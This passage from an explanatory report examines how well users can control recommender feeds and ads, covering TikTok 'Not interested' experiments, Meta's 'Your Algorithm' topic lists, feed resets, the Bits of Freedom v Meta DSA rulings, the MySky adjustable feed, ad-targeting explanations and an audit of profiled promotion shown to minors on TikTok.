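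| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Runs in which the topic came back after skipping | Runs in which the topic came back after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

In the five runs where the button didn't do better, there was no significant difference between the two methods. A user who got one of those feeds would have gained little from long-pressing. Chance in TikTok's selection of videos probably accounts for much of the variation between runs, and it may also help explain why some people are convinced the button works while others call it useless.

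### What the "relapses" were

The last two columns show what the team calls a relapse. After 200 videos of pressing or skipping, one account of each kind carried on as before for another 200 while its twin changed its behaviour. If the twin then got significantly more videos on the topic, the team counted a relapse. The topic did not have to return to its old level to count, although in many cases it came to dominate the feed again.

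Press coverage made this sound as if the button's effect wears off. Northeastern Global News wrote that rejected topics "may begin popping up again within minutes after stopping", meaning after the user stops pressing the button. Ammon News' *TikTok’s “Not Interested” buttons fails you in merely a few minutes* (2026) also called the relief temporary, and the Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*, said the videos return once users stop marking them.

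But the accounts that relapsed were also watching the cooking videos after they stopped giving negative feedback. Those that had been skipping the videos began to watch them in full, while those that had been pressing the button had watched them all along and simply stopped pressing it. The university's article does mention this further down, saying that one group "simply watched the videos instead".

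The experiment had no account that stopped pressing "Not interested" and then skipped videos on the topic, as Ana might if she were still tired of poker but had given up on the button. It is therefore unclear from these results whether her feed would stay free of poker. Mozilla found no sign that the effect of YouTube's controls faded over several weeks, but that effect was small to begin with. TikTok had not replied to Northeastern Global News when the article appeared.

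### Should the old instruction or the new behaviour win?

Suppose Ana taps "Not interested" on poker videos in March. In June she watches four poker videos to the end, and her feed fills up with poker again. TikTok could say it noticed that she had changed her mind, but Ana could reply that she never took back what she told it in March.

There is a good case for following a user's new behaviour over an old "Not interested" press. People get interested in things they were once sick of, and few would remember rejecting a topic months earlier. Some people press the button by accident, or because of one bad video. Liu and colleagues mention that some people avoid YouTube's controls because they think the effects can't be reversed, and they would be right if the button banned a subject for good.

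The case for the old instruction is that a person who presses "Not interested" on a topic she has been watching is trying to overrule her own habits. The button can't serve that purpose if watching can cancel the press. In Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, Becca Ricks, who co-wrote the Mozilla report, made the related complaint that it is somewhat paternalistic of platforms to infer what people want from their behaviour when they could ask them.

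Basing recommendations on behaviour also has a drawback that counts of unwanted videos don't measure. In Mozilla's survey, people described avoiding videos they would have enjoyed because they feared that one click would bring dozens more. One person logged out of YouTube to watch Super Bowl commercials. If an instruction held until the user withdrew it, she could watch one poker video at a friend's suggestion without worrying about next week's feed.

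The stakes depend on the topic. For cooking, the worst outcome is a dull feed. But a person who is trying to give up gambling may press the button on a good day and watch betting videos on a bad one, when she most needs the earlier instruction to hold. For topics like that, the platform should keep to the instruction until the user explicitly cancels it. For harmless topics, it could ask once, after the second or third video, whether the user wants to see the topic again, which would be less of a nuisance than weeks of pressing the button.

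On TikTok, the topic came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping but in only 5 of 15 after pressing "Not interested", so earlier presses seem to offer some protection against later viewing. Betting returned less often than cooking or fitness. TikTok's rules limit gambling content and there is less of it to recommend, and either might be the reason. The experiment doesn't show that TikTok deliberately protects people who have rejected the topic.

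Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-wrote the TikTok study, argued in Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labeled is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads or manipulates users. He thinks this would violate the DSA. The principle is sound but difficult to apply to a button whose label describes only how the user feels. Nobody told Ana there was a rule about what would happen if she watched poker again, so she never agreed to one.

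### What "works" can mean

"Not interested" works on both platforms, at least in the weakest sense. All three experiments found fewer unwanted videos after people or accounts had used it. These findings contradict a comparison Mozilla made before it had any results, when it likened YouTube's controls to pedestrian crossing buttons that do nothing.

Most users would ask for more than that. They want the topic to become rare after effort that seems reasonable, and to stay rare. TikTok met the first demand in the cooking test, after about ten presses in 200 videos. YouTube met it on the homepage after 40 presses, but not in the recommendations beside a playing video. The few scattered presses that Mozilla recorded had far too little effect to meet it. The two experiments with strong effects were too short to show whether a topic stays rare, but the TikTok results suggest that this depends on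 what the user watches next.

A success rate for the button therefore means little without the number of presses, the page and the user's later viewing. It also needs a date, because both YouTube studies are four years old. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, compared the controls on five platforms popular with teenagers. In November 2026, Moy still saw "little understanding" of how such tools change people's feeds, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*.

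The companies could clear up much of the confusion with a short notice next to the button. YouTube's might read: "If you press this on every poker video you see, most of them will disappear from your homepage. It won't change what we suggest beside a video you're watching. If you start watching poker again, we may bring it back." Ana might not like the last sentence, but she would know how much work to expect, and researchers could test the notice with a few matched accounts.

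## Choosing topics, resetting the feed and switching profiling off

Ana can press "Not interested" only after a poker video has appeared in her feed. Platforms also offer controls that work in advance. She can choose the topics she wants, clear what the system has learned about her, or switch to a feed without profiling.

### Topic lists and written requests

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows users a list of topics it predicts they like. They can remove topics, add new ones and name others they want to see less of. Instagram rolled it out for Reels in December 2025. Social Media Today reports that testing began in October 2025 and that the control reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

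On 13 October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot to its own version, so users can describe what they want in a sentence. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that the chatbot covers the main feed and Reels and that Facebook promises an immediate response. The company may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Not interested". In Meta's example of the cousin's convertible, the user could then say whether she wants to see less about cars or less of the cousin.

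Language models made these lists possible. A recommender system gives each post coordinates, with similar posts close together, but people can't read the coordinates. In a June 2026 essay reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains that a language model can name a cluster of posts, such as "men's fashion". Users can then see the name and object to it. Mosseri also concedes that choosing whom to follow "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape the feed once recommendations took over.

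Listing a topic doesn't guarantee that the system will identify it correctly. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and soon got a clip with that label that showed freestyle skiing. Instagram rejected "ads" as a topic to see less of but accepted "sponsored content" and "AI". The reporter suspected that choosing "AI" would reduce videos about AI, not videos made with it.

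TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. Trattner (2026) notes in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that TikTok says its topic settings don't remove a subject entirely. If a keyword filter only reads text, it could also miss a poker video whose caption never mentions poker. Kaplan and colleagues list keyword filters among TikTok's controls, but their experiments tested only "Not interested" and skipping.

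### How a sentence enters the ranking

One way to use a written request is to treat it as another signal. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a method that predicts how well each post fits the request and adds the prediction to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + (weight × predicted fit with the request)

After Ana pressed "Not interested" in the invented example, the poker video scored 4.05 and the gardening video 2.70. Suppose she then writes "more gardening, less poker", and a language model rates the fit of the gardening video at 0.9 and that of the poker video at 0. If the company gives her request a weight of 1, the gardening video rises to 3.60 and still ranks below the poker video. With a weight of 2, it rises to 4.50 and ranks first. Ana's sentence is much clearer than a button press, but its effect again depends on a weight she can't see.

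Meta's "Your Algorithm" does more than this. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, describes how it works. A language model reads a condensed record of Ana's recent activity and suggests, in words, what she might be interested in. The system then searches her history for events that support each interest, drops any interest with fewer than three, and shows her some of the rest.

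When Ana adds gardening, the system searches for the word and for posts near "gardening" on its map, then adds the results to the pool of candidates for her feed. Without this step, the pool might contain no gardening videos for the ranking formula to promote. The system then raises the scores of gardening videos for a while and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It also counts how many she has seen lately, so that gardening doesn't fill her feed. If she removes poker, a filter takes out videos from the matching clusters.

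The list Ana sees is fairly accurate but incomplete. In a review by 393 users, about 88.5 percent of the displayed interests were accurate. When people rejected one, the most common reason (41 percent) was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it, a familiar weakness of implicit signals. Compared with no rule, the three-event rule raised precision from 69.9 to 77.4 percent but lowered recall, the share of interests in a reference profile that it recovered, from 46.2 to 28.7 percent. Poker might therefore be missing from Ana's list even though her viewing still brings it into her feed, and she would have to type it in herself.

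### What Meta measured

On the day people added new interests, Instagram showed the average user at least one matching video for 79.6 percent of those interests. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. Guo and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning users to versions of Instagram with parts of the system removed. Without any of the parts that deliver requested topics, the share of interests with a match fell by 33.5 percentage points. The two measurements use slightly different definitions, but together they suggest that nearly half of the new interests would have produced a match without the feature.

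The search for extra candidates contributed 13.7 points, the reserved places 11.1 and the higher scores 8.7. These figures depend on the order in which the team removed the parts. Still, a platform that only adjusted scores would probably deliver much less of what users ask for.

One matching video a day is also an easy standard to meet. A stricter one is that matching videos make up at least 5 percent of recommendations, which was true for 82.6 percent of eligible users with a declared interest. A separate AI model classified 87.2 percent of the matches as on topic, so roughly one in eight was a mistake like the skiing clip.

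People liked 11.55 percent of the matching videos, against 9.90 percent of their other recommendations, but spent 10 percent less time on them and skipped them slightly more often. These are simple comparisons within the same group of users, so they don't prove that asking for a topic caused the difference. They do show Ana's dilemma on a large scale, because a ranking based mainly on likes would favour the videos people asked for, while one based mainly on watch time would favour the others.

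The evidence on removals is weaker. Meta compared its existing filter with a version that also lowered the scores of similar videos. The stronger version reduced the share of removed interests that reappeared by 11.8 percent on the same day and by 24.0 percent at 28 days. The existing filter therefore let some removed topics through, but Meta gives only relative figures, so the actual rate is unknown. If half of all removed interests had come back within 28 days under the existing filter, 38 percent would still come back under the stronger one, and Ana would call that a failure. If 4 percent had come back, about 3 percent still would, and she might not notice.

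### When the user's behaviour contradicts her request

Suppose Ana removes poker from her list and then watches a poker video at a friend's suggestion. The system Guo and colleagues describe stores her removal separately from its own inferences and gives it precedence until she changes it, so later viewing shouldn't put poker back on the list.

The feed is harder to predict because the ordinary recommender goes on learning from what she watches and can offer her poker videos that the filter fails to recognise. Poker could therefore return to her feed even if her list stayed correct. According to Trattner, Meta says it combines written instructions with its existing signals on Facebook, which leaves open how far one can outweigh the other.

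Added topics may also come to depend on behaviour. The higher scores are temporary, and after an initial period the system searches for fresh videos on an added interest only if that interest passes a threshold of recent views. If Ana asked for gardening but kept skipping the videos, her request would apparently stay on the list, but the system would stop searching for more. That seems reasonable for a request to see more of something, since the user loses little if the system stops searching.

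Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. Trattner argues that a pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a "show less" request can adapt. The interface would have to tell people which they were choosing, because someone may want fewer disaster videos for a month or may never want to see another.

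Meta's staff built the system they measured, and the Engadget reporter's trial, though independent, was a single informal one. Outside researchers could test whether a request to remove a topic outweighs later viewing by using forty accounts with the same long history of watching poker. They would remove poker from "Your Algorithm" on half of the accounts. In each half, they would then skip every poker video on ten accounts and watch every fifth one to the end on the other ten. If the request matters more, poker should stay about equally rare on all the accounts where it was removed. If viewing matters more, the accounts where poker was removed but still watched should end up with almost as much of it as those where it was watched and never removed. The test should last at least four weeks, the longest period for which Meta reports results, and the researchers should also record whether poker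 reappears on the list.

A topic control also has to be easy to find. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that Mosseri showed prototypes with a pull-down gesture in the feed and a prompt on individual reels. Meta updated *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, its system card for recommended posts, on 29 June 2026, the month "Your Algorithm" reached the main feed. The card's section on customising the feed doesn't mention the control.

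### Resetting the feed

Removing topics one at a time is slow for someone who dislikes most of her feed. In November 2024, Instagram announced a reset for recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that it would let people start over in Explore, Reels and the feed and review the accounts they follow, but would not delete their data from the app. The reset therefore changes what the recommender uses, while Meta keeps the underlying records.

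A reset also keeps the accounts a person follows unless she chooses to unfollow them. If Ana follows three poker players, she will still follow them after the reset, and they give the system an obvious clue about what to suggest next. Even if poker was her only complaint, she loses the gardening recommendations she was happy with.

Trattner notes that Instagram starts personalising again as soon as people interact with new posts. How quickly an old interest could return depends on what the person does, but Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok accounts, which started with no history, give a rough idea. On the account whose feed was 44.5 percent sports betting, the researchers had only searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results before they began scrolling. Someone who reset her feed and went straight back to betting videos could probably rebuild much of the old feed in a day. It would take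 most people longer, because their interests are more varied than those used for these accounts.

A good test of a reset would compare three accounts: one that has been reset, a new one that follows the same people, and one that kept its history. If the reset works, the reset account should resemble the new one from the first video and relearn an old interest no faster than the new account learns it. Faster relearning would suggest that the system had kept part of the old profile. The test is worth running because New York State has alleged that TikTok gave some users a reset tool that did nothing.

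EU law doesn't guarantee users a full reset. Trattner points out that neither Article 27 nor Article 38 of the DSA creates a general requirement to offer one.

### What remains when profiling is off

Article 38 guarantees users of very large platforms a feed without profiling. Such a feed still needs rules for choosing posts, which can use the accounts a person follows, the time of each post, the person's search terms, or overall popularity. A feed of the most popular posts would be the same for everybody but would still favour whatever draws the most reactions.

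On Instagram, users tap "Following" on the home screen to see posts and reels whose selection and order, according to Meta, aren't personalised. On tablets, another option, "Latest", shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. If Ana follows no poker players, switching to "Following" should remove poker more reliably than any button, except in friends' posts and ads. It also removes every gardening video from accounts she doesn't follow.

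The effect of a feed without profiling depends on how long it stays on. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body of the Council of Europe, Meta didn't display its chronological option prominently before the Dutch case, and the app went back to the profiled feed after the user closed it. Meta could correctly say that it offered a feed without profiling, but someone who opened Instagram ten times a day had to choose that feed ten times to avoid profiling.

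### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator about this design in April 2025. In September, Bits of Freedom sued Meta over it in Amsterdam. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, describes the case as the first legal decision on user control of recommender systems under the DSA.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Article 38 and Article 27(3), which requires direct and easy access to a choice between versions of a recommender system. The judges reasoned that a person chooses a feed without profiling deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app doesn't show that she has changed her mind. They said that making her choose again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes her autonomy. The same reasoning would support Trattner's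 view that watching one video shouldn't cancel an instruction, although the court ruled only on the choice of feed.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last when Dutch users move around the apps or close them. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page on Android, and in Reels on both platforms. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months.

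The judges had treated the matter as urgent partly because of the Dutch parliamentary elections on 29 October. The day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until 31 December. The remedy worked, but too late for the election. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, which was half the minimum time it had said it needed. Meta said technical problems delayed the changes until mid-March for about 4 percent of users.

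By the time of the appeal hearing, Meta had dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but only for this appeal. It still disagrees with the finding and plans to contest it in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance at €100,000 a day.

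Bits of Freedom lost on two points that matter for other platforms. It argued that a small "v" beside "For You" was too obscure a way to lead iPhone users to the other feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that Instagram removes essential functions when someone chooses the feed without profiling. Neither court decided whether that is lawful, because the organisation hadn't attached a specific demand to the complaint. A platform could therefore make the choice of a feed without profiling permanent and still discourage it by making that feed less useful.

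In May 2026 Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court had not ruled by 30 July, when Fabbri described the case. It will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reconsider the facts. If Meta wins, it may be able to bring back the version it uses in the rest of the EU. Bits of Freedom (2026) reported in February that most Dutch users can choose between the two timelines. The same law applies elsewhere in the EU, but users there have no such court order.

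Meta has argued that the European Commission and regulators should decide the issue, not national courts. A single rule across Europe has some merit, but Fabbri notes that the Commission has not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires here. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to help it find out how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

### What people see in a chronological feed

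According to The Next Web, users still ask Instagram for a chronological feed of people they follow. Instagram already had one when they asked. Some may not have known about it, while others probably wanted it to be the default.

Experiments give mixed evidence about what users would get from a different feed. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a study in *Nature*, randomly assigned people to different feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and asked them to use it normally for eight weeks. According to the summary in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, the study had 2,000 participants, and the feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement showed more posts that were emotional, moralising, toxic or about conflict between groups than the chronological feed did. A third feed, designed by the researchers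 to diversify what people saw, also reduced such posts, and people enjoyed the platform about as much.

Chronological feeds have their own biases. In *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, DiResta and Kramer (2026) point out that whoever posts most often becomes the most visible and that users struggle to discover people outside their network. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in which people with a chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and spent less time on both apps.

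These findings are compatible because a chronological feed removes the platform's preference for posts that provoke reactions but passes on whatever the followed accounts publish, so its effect depends on whom people follow. The experiments assigned feeds to people, so they don't show how many would choose a chronological feed or stay with it. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which suggests why a company might not want to make the option prominent.

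In September 2026, Australia's federal government was considering rules that would let users opt out of algorithmic feeds and switch to a chronological view. In The AIMN's *Why an algorithm 'choice' is meaningless without transparency* (2026), the clinical psychologist Vasileios Stavropoulos argues that an opt-out isn't consent, because hardly anyone can describe what these systems select for. He also doubts that a chronological feed is automatically safer for teenagers. He wants platforms to state plainly what the feed selects for, keep the user's chosen setting in place and let independent researchers verify what changes.

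The Dutch experience supports his second condition in particular. If an Australian law required only a switch, a platform could comply by offering one that turned off whenever the user closed the app.

### MySky, a feed with adjustable weights

Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University created MySky, a Bluesky feed that gives users far more choice than an on-off switch. In *GreenEarth is now MySky* (2026), Stray put its audience at over 60,000 people a day in August.

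Its settings follow the stages of an ordinary recommender system. Users first decide where the posts come from. In a screenshot that DiResta and Kramer include, 30 percent come from accounts the user follows, 20 percent from posts those accounts liked, 25 percent from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25 percent from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also limit the feed to the last few hours or extend it to a week.

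MySky then gives each post two scores, one for how likely the user is to react to it and one for how constructive it is. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) explains in *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* that an angry post can still count as constructive if it helps people relate to one another across a disagreement. The two scores have equal weight by default. Suppose an insulting post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a thoughtful one scores 0.5 and 0.6.

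| Weights the user sets | Insulting post | Thoughtful post | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement 0.5, constructiveness 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 | The thoughtful post |
| Engagement 0.8, constructiveness 0.2 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.40 + 0.12 = 0.52 | The insulting post |

A user who dislikes the result can change the weights, which also lets her adjust how much profiling shapes her feed. If she set the shares for liked topics and popular posts to zero and turned engagement down, the feed would depend much less on her past behaviour without being chronological.

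MySky also has a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel. It shows where a post came from and how each part of the ranking contributed to its position, according to *MySky*, a September 2026 article by Stray on the website of AT Protocol, the technology behind Bluesky. This avoids the main weakness of TikTok's notices, because the explanation comes from the calculation itself. A user who finds that engagement pushed a post to the top can lower the engagement slider.

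Some of the system remains hard to understand. A trained model still predicts engagement, and another score reflects the designers' judgment of what is "constructive". The code is open, so outsiders can inspect it or run their own copy, but Stray estimates that running the whole system costs thousands of dollars a month. He plans to let users describe their ideal feed in their own words. A language model would score each post against that description, and users could adjust how much the score counts.

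This would let Ana decide how far a written request should outweigh her viewing habits, but only if she opened the settings. For anyone who never does, Stray and DiResta have made that choice, just as Meta makes it for Ana on Instagram.

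## Advertising: preferences, explanations and limits on profiling

Even in Instagram's "Following" feed, Ana may see ads for poker sites. Advertising is a separate case because two parties choose who sees each ad. The advertiser describes an audience, and the platform uses models to select which people in that audience see the ad. Ana may have some control over the first step but not the second.

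### How an advertisement reaches a user

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps. The advertiser sets criteria such as age, location and interests, and chooses a goal, such as maximizing clicks. When Ana's screen has room for an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction. It uses her profile, the time of day, her device and what she is looking at to predict how she will respond to each ad, and these predictions help determine which one she sees.

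Suppose a platform ranks ads by the advertiser's bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. A poker site runs one campaign for people with an interest in "poker" and another for all adults in Ana's country. Ana deletes "poker" from the interests in her ad settings, so the first campaign can no longer reach her, but the second still can. Because she has watched a lot of poker, the platform predicts a 4 percent chance that she will click, which makes the poker site's €1 bid worth 4 cents. A garden centre bids €1.50, but its predicted chance is 2 percent, so its bid is worth only 3 cents. Ana still sees the poker ad because her deletion removed only a label that advertisers could select, and the platform kept using her viewing history to predict her clicks.

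Advertisers don't fully control the second step either. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes work with a US state agency to make the delivery of its Google ads less skewed by gender. An agency can counter the skew by targeting men and women directly, but it then misses everyone whose gender Google hasn't inferred, because Google offers no way to target that group. The paper presents a way to split the budget that included these people.

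According to Benzaamia and colleagues, advertisers also increasingly let the platform's AI choose the criteria. If a poker site asks the platform to find likely customers, the site never selects a "poker" interest, so deleting that interest won't keep Ana out of the audience.

### Explanations of advertisements

Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices in 2014. In 2018, Andreou and colleagues found that the notices were often incomplete or misleading because Facebook didn't disclose every attribute used in targeting. For example, if a poker site targets people over 25 who like poker, but the notice mentions only age, a user will probably assume that everyone her age gets the ad. Later studies, summarised by Benzaamia and colleagues, found that advertisers routinely used sensitive attributes and data from outside companies that the notices rarely mentioned.

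The EU has since made these explanations mandatory. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to tell users, for each ad, on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it, which main parameters determined who would see it, and how to change those parameters. Ana therefore has a right to an explanation of an individual poker ad, but not of an individual poker video.

Benzaamia and colleagues tested how well platforms meet this duty by analysing 48,511 notices from users in Germany who had installed the browser extension Who Targets Me. Most came from Facebook, where the records go back to 2017. To compare platforms, the team sampled 3,500 notices from each of four services between September 2024 and March 2025. It also checked each company's public advertising archive, a searchable record of the ads it has shown.

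| Service | Notices shown to users | Targeting information in the public archive |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Detailed and fairly consistent; they separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's inferences, but mostly for interest-based ads | Only demographics and location |
| YouTube | Mostly generic; they don't separate the two | Broad categories; 46.5% of the attributes shown to users are missing |
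| X | More precise than YouTube's, but sometimes state that no reason is available; they don't separate the two | Detailed but unlabelled codes; 28.9% of the attributes shown to users are missing |

Meta's notices now at least partly distinguish the two steps, but none of the four services explained where its data came from in enough detail for users to act. In controlled experiments on YouTube, the notices left out some targeting criteria, the same kind of fault that Andreou and colleagues had found on Facebook.

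Behavioural targeting, based on interests and past activity, accounted for 33 percent of the reasons given for ads on Instagram and 13 percent on YouTube. Advertisers may use it more often on Instagram, or YouTube may mention it less often when they use it. Researchers can't tell which by counting notices alone. They would also need to know what the advertisers had selected.

The missing distinction matters most for an ad like the poker site's second campaign. The explanation "You are an adult in this country" would fully describe what the advertiser chose but omit the prediction that made the ad win the auction. Ana would conclude that she could do nothing about the ad, although deleting her viewing history might have helped.

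### A user who tried to remove distressing ads

In 2021 the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, with the researcher Piotr Sapiezynski, studied the Facebook feed of a woman it called Joanna. One of her parents had died of cancer, she had a small child, and she kept seeing ads about serious illness. Panoptykon analysed more than 2,000 ads over two months and reported in EDRi's *Algorithms of trauma* (2021) that about one in five concerned health. Many of those showed terminally ill children or mentioned fertility problems. Facebook had assigned her 21 health-related interests, including "oncology", "genetic disorder" and "spinal muscular atrophy".

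Joanna then disabled health-related interests and asked to see fewer ads about parenting. Advertisers stopped reaching her through the interests she had removed, but Facebook inferred new ones, including "Intensive Care Unit" and "Magnetic Resonance Imaging". Parenting ads became rarer at first and then increased again. After two months, the number of disturbing ads was almost back to its original level. The changes apparently had no effect on the ads that troubled her most, which were about prenatal and infant health.

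A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company tells people "removing interests or hiding topics will not stop every related ad", according to Open Rights Group's *Bad Ads* (2025). The warning about the setting's limits is fair, but it doesn't explain why Facebook would assign "Intensive Care Unit" to someone who had just disabled health interests.

The study followed one user and had no matched account for comparison, so it can't show how many health ads Joanna would have seen if she hadn't changed her settings. The evidence about her interests is stronger, because Panoptykon could see old ones disappear and new ones appear. Joanna also used her right under EU data protection law to ask Facebook which data particular ads and her health interests were based on. By October 2021 she hadn't received a meaningful answer.

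The second study, in June and July 2023, tested Facebook's "suggested for you" posts rather than ads. Fundacja Panoptykon's *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023) reports that Joanna saw more than 2,500 of them in just under two months. Of these, 1,416 were on subjects she found distressing, an average of 27 a day. Typical headlines described young people dying suddenly or harmless-looking symptoms that turned out to be signs of cancer.

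For a week, Joanna clicked a button to hide every post about death or illness, then stopped and waited. According to Open Rights Group, such posts became rarer for a few days and then more common than before she started. Panoptykon concluded that the button didn't work. Its press release includes no reply from Meta.

Sapiezynski attributed the increase to Facebook treating even a click on the hide button as engagement. He added that Joanna's record still resembled those of people who engage with such posts. He may be right, but the study can't confirm it, and the increase might partly reflect what was in the news. His later TikTok experiment with Kaplan and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it didn't test what happens when a user stops using the button but still dislikes the topic, as Joanna did.

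Someone who is anxious about her health may find it hard to scroll past a headline about a cancer symptom, and a system that rewards dwell time would count her fear as interest.

Platforms can also limit ad targeting for all users by removing sensitive interests from the options they offer advertisers. Facebook promised to do this, but The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove Sensitive Ads. Here's What It Left Behind* (2022) found potentially sensitive options still available. Facebook removed several of them after reporters asked about them, and called the removal "an ongoing process". It wouldn't explain how it decides what is sensitive.

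The EU's DSA now goes further. Article 26(3) forbids ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, which include data about health and religion. The reach of this ban depends largely on whether an inferred interest counts as such data. When campaigners showed in 2021 that advertisers could target people in Northern Ireland by their interest in Protestantism or the Catholic Church, a Facebook spokesperson argued that interests reflect people's activity on Facebook, "not their personal attributes". By the same argument, an interest in "oncology" would reveal nothing about Joanna's health. But a company that uses the interest to choose her ads is treating it as a fact about her, and she might want the law's protection given the ads she received.

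### The TikTok audit of advertising to minors

Article 28(2) of the DSA bans ads based on profiling, whatever the user's ad preferences, when a platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested how the ban works on TikTok in December 2025.

The study used four pairs of scripted accounts, each with a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21 of the same gender and with the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The accounts used TikTok's website through connections in Germany and revealed their age only through the date of birth entered at registration. On the first day, they searched for their topic and engaged with videos about it. For the next ten days, they browsed the main feed for an hour a day, with both accounts in a pair running at the same time. They watched, liked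 and bookmarked every video on their topic and skipped the rest.

An AI model then examined three frames from each video and sorted the commercial videos into three groups. Formal ads carried the "Ad" or "Sponsored" label that TikTok adds when an advertiser pays it. Disclosed promotion carried a label the creator chose, either "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content". Undisclosed promotion had no such label but showed signs of advertising, such as a discount code.

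Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos from the beauty, fitness and gaming accounts and agreed with the model's grouping about nine times in ten. The team dropped the two politics accounts because their feeds had filled with AI-made satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the researchers to classify. The other six accounts were shown 7,095 videos, of which the model classified 1,346 as commercial.

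To measure profiling, the team calculated the share of an account's ads that matched its interest. The baseline was the share of ads on that topic among accounts in the same age group with other interests. The table combines disclosed and undisclosed promotion because the ban covers neither.

| Account | Formal ads | Formal ads on its topic | Baseline | Other promotion | Other promotion on its topic | Baseline |
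|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, age 16 | 21 | 1 (5%) | 29% | 148 | 136 (92%) | 6% |
| Beauty, age 21 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 17% | 240 | 154 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, age 17 | 0 | none | 4% | 45 | 40 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, age 20 | 301 | 58 (19%) | 9% | 233 | 214 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, age 16 | 7 | 3 (43%) | 10% | 44 | 41 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, age 21 | 208 | 49 (24%) | 9% | 93 | 82 (88%) | 1% |

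Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the ban. The minors interested in fitness and gaming saw seven formal ads in total, while the matching adults saw 509. The adults' ads matched their interests significantly more often than the baseline, which the law allows.

The evidence that TikTok didn't profile the minors is weaker, because the three of them saw only 28 formal ads in total. Three of the seven shown to the gaming account were about gaming. This gap was significant in the team's test, but the team considers the numbers too small for a reliable conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, supports that caution, giving a probability of about 8 percent for a gap this large if there were no profiling. In the beauty pair, the 16-year-old saw more formal ads than the adult, which also doesn't fit the general pattern.

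The result for other promotion is much clearer. Of the 237 such videos that the minors saw, 217 matched their interests. For the beauty account, the match rate was 86 percentage points above the baseline. TikTok showed minors far fewer formal ads than adults (about 1 percent of their videos, compared with 11 percent) but almost as much other promotion (10 percent, compared with 12 percent).

The team writes that this profiling was five to eight times as strong as the profiling in adults' formal ads. That comparison is less informative than it seems because it involves two different systems, the ordinary recommender and the formal ad system. The accounts had liked and bookmarked beauty videos for days, so TikTok's recommender sent them more beauty videos, including some that promoted products. The audit doesn't report how many non-commercial videos matched each account's interest. If about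 90 percent did, TikTok was treating promotional videos like any others. The minor would still be receiving promotion chosen from her profile, but the remedy would have to change the ordinary recommender, not a hidden advertising system.

Some of the undisclosed promotion may not have been advertising. The team instructed its model to look for product names and endorsements as well as prices and discount codes, so it could have counted an unpaid fan's praise for a lipstick as advertising. Neither the model nor the people checking it could determine whether anyone had been paid. Such mistakes would inflate the measured amount of hidden advertising, but they could hardly explain why the gaming account saw gaming promotion and the beauty account saw almost no gaming promotion.

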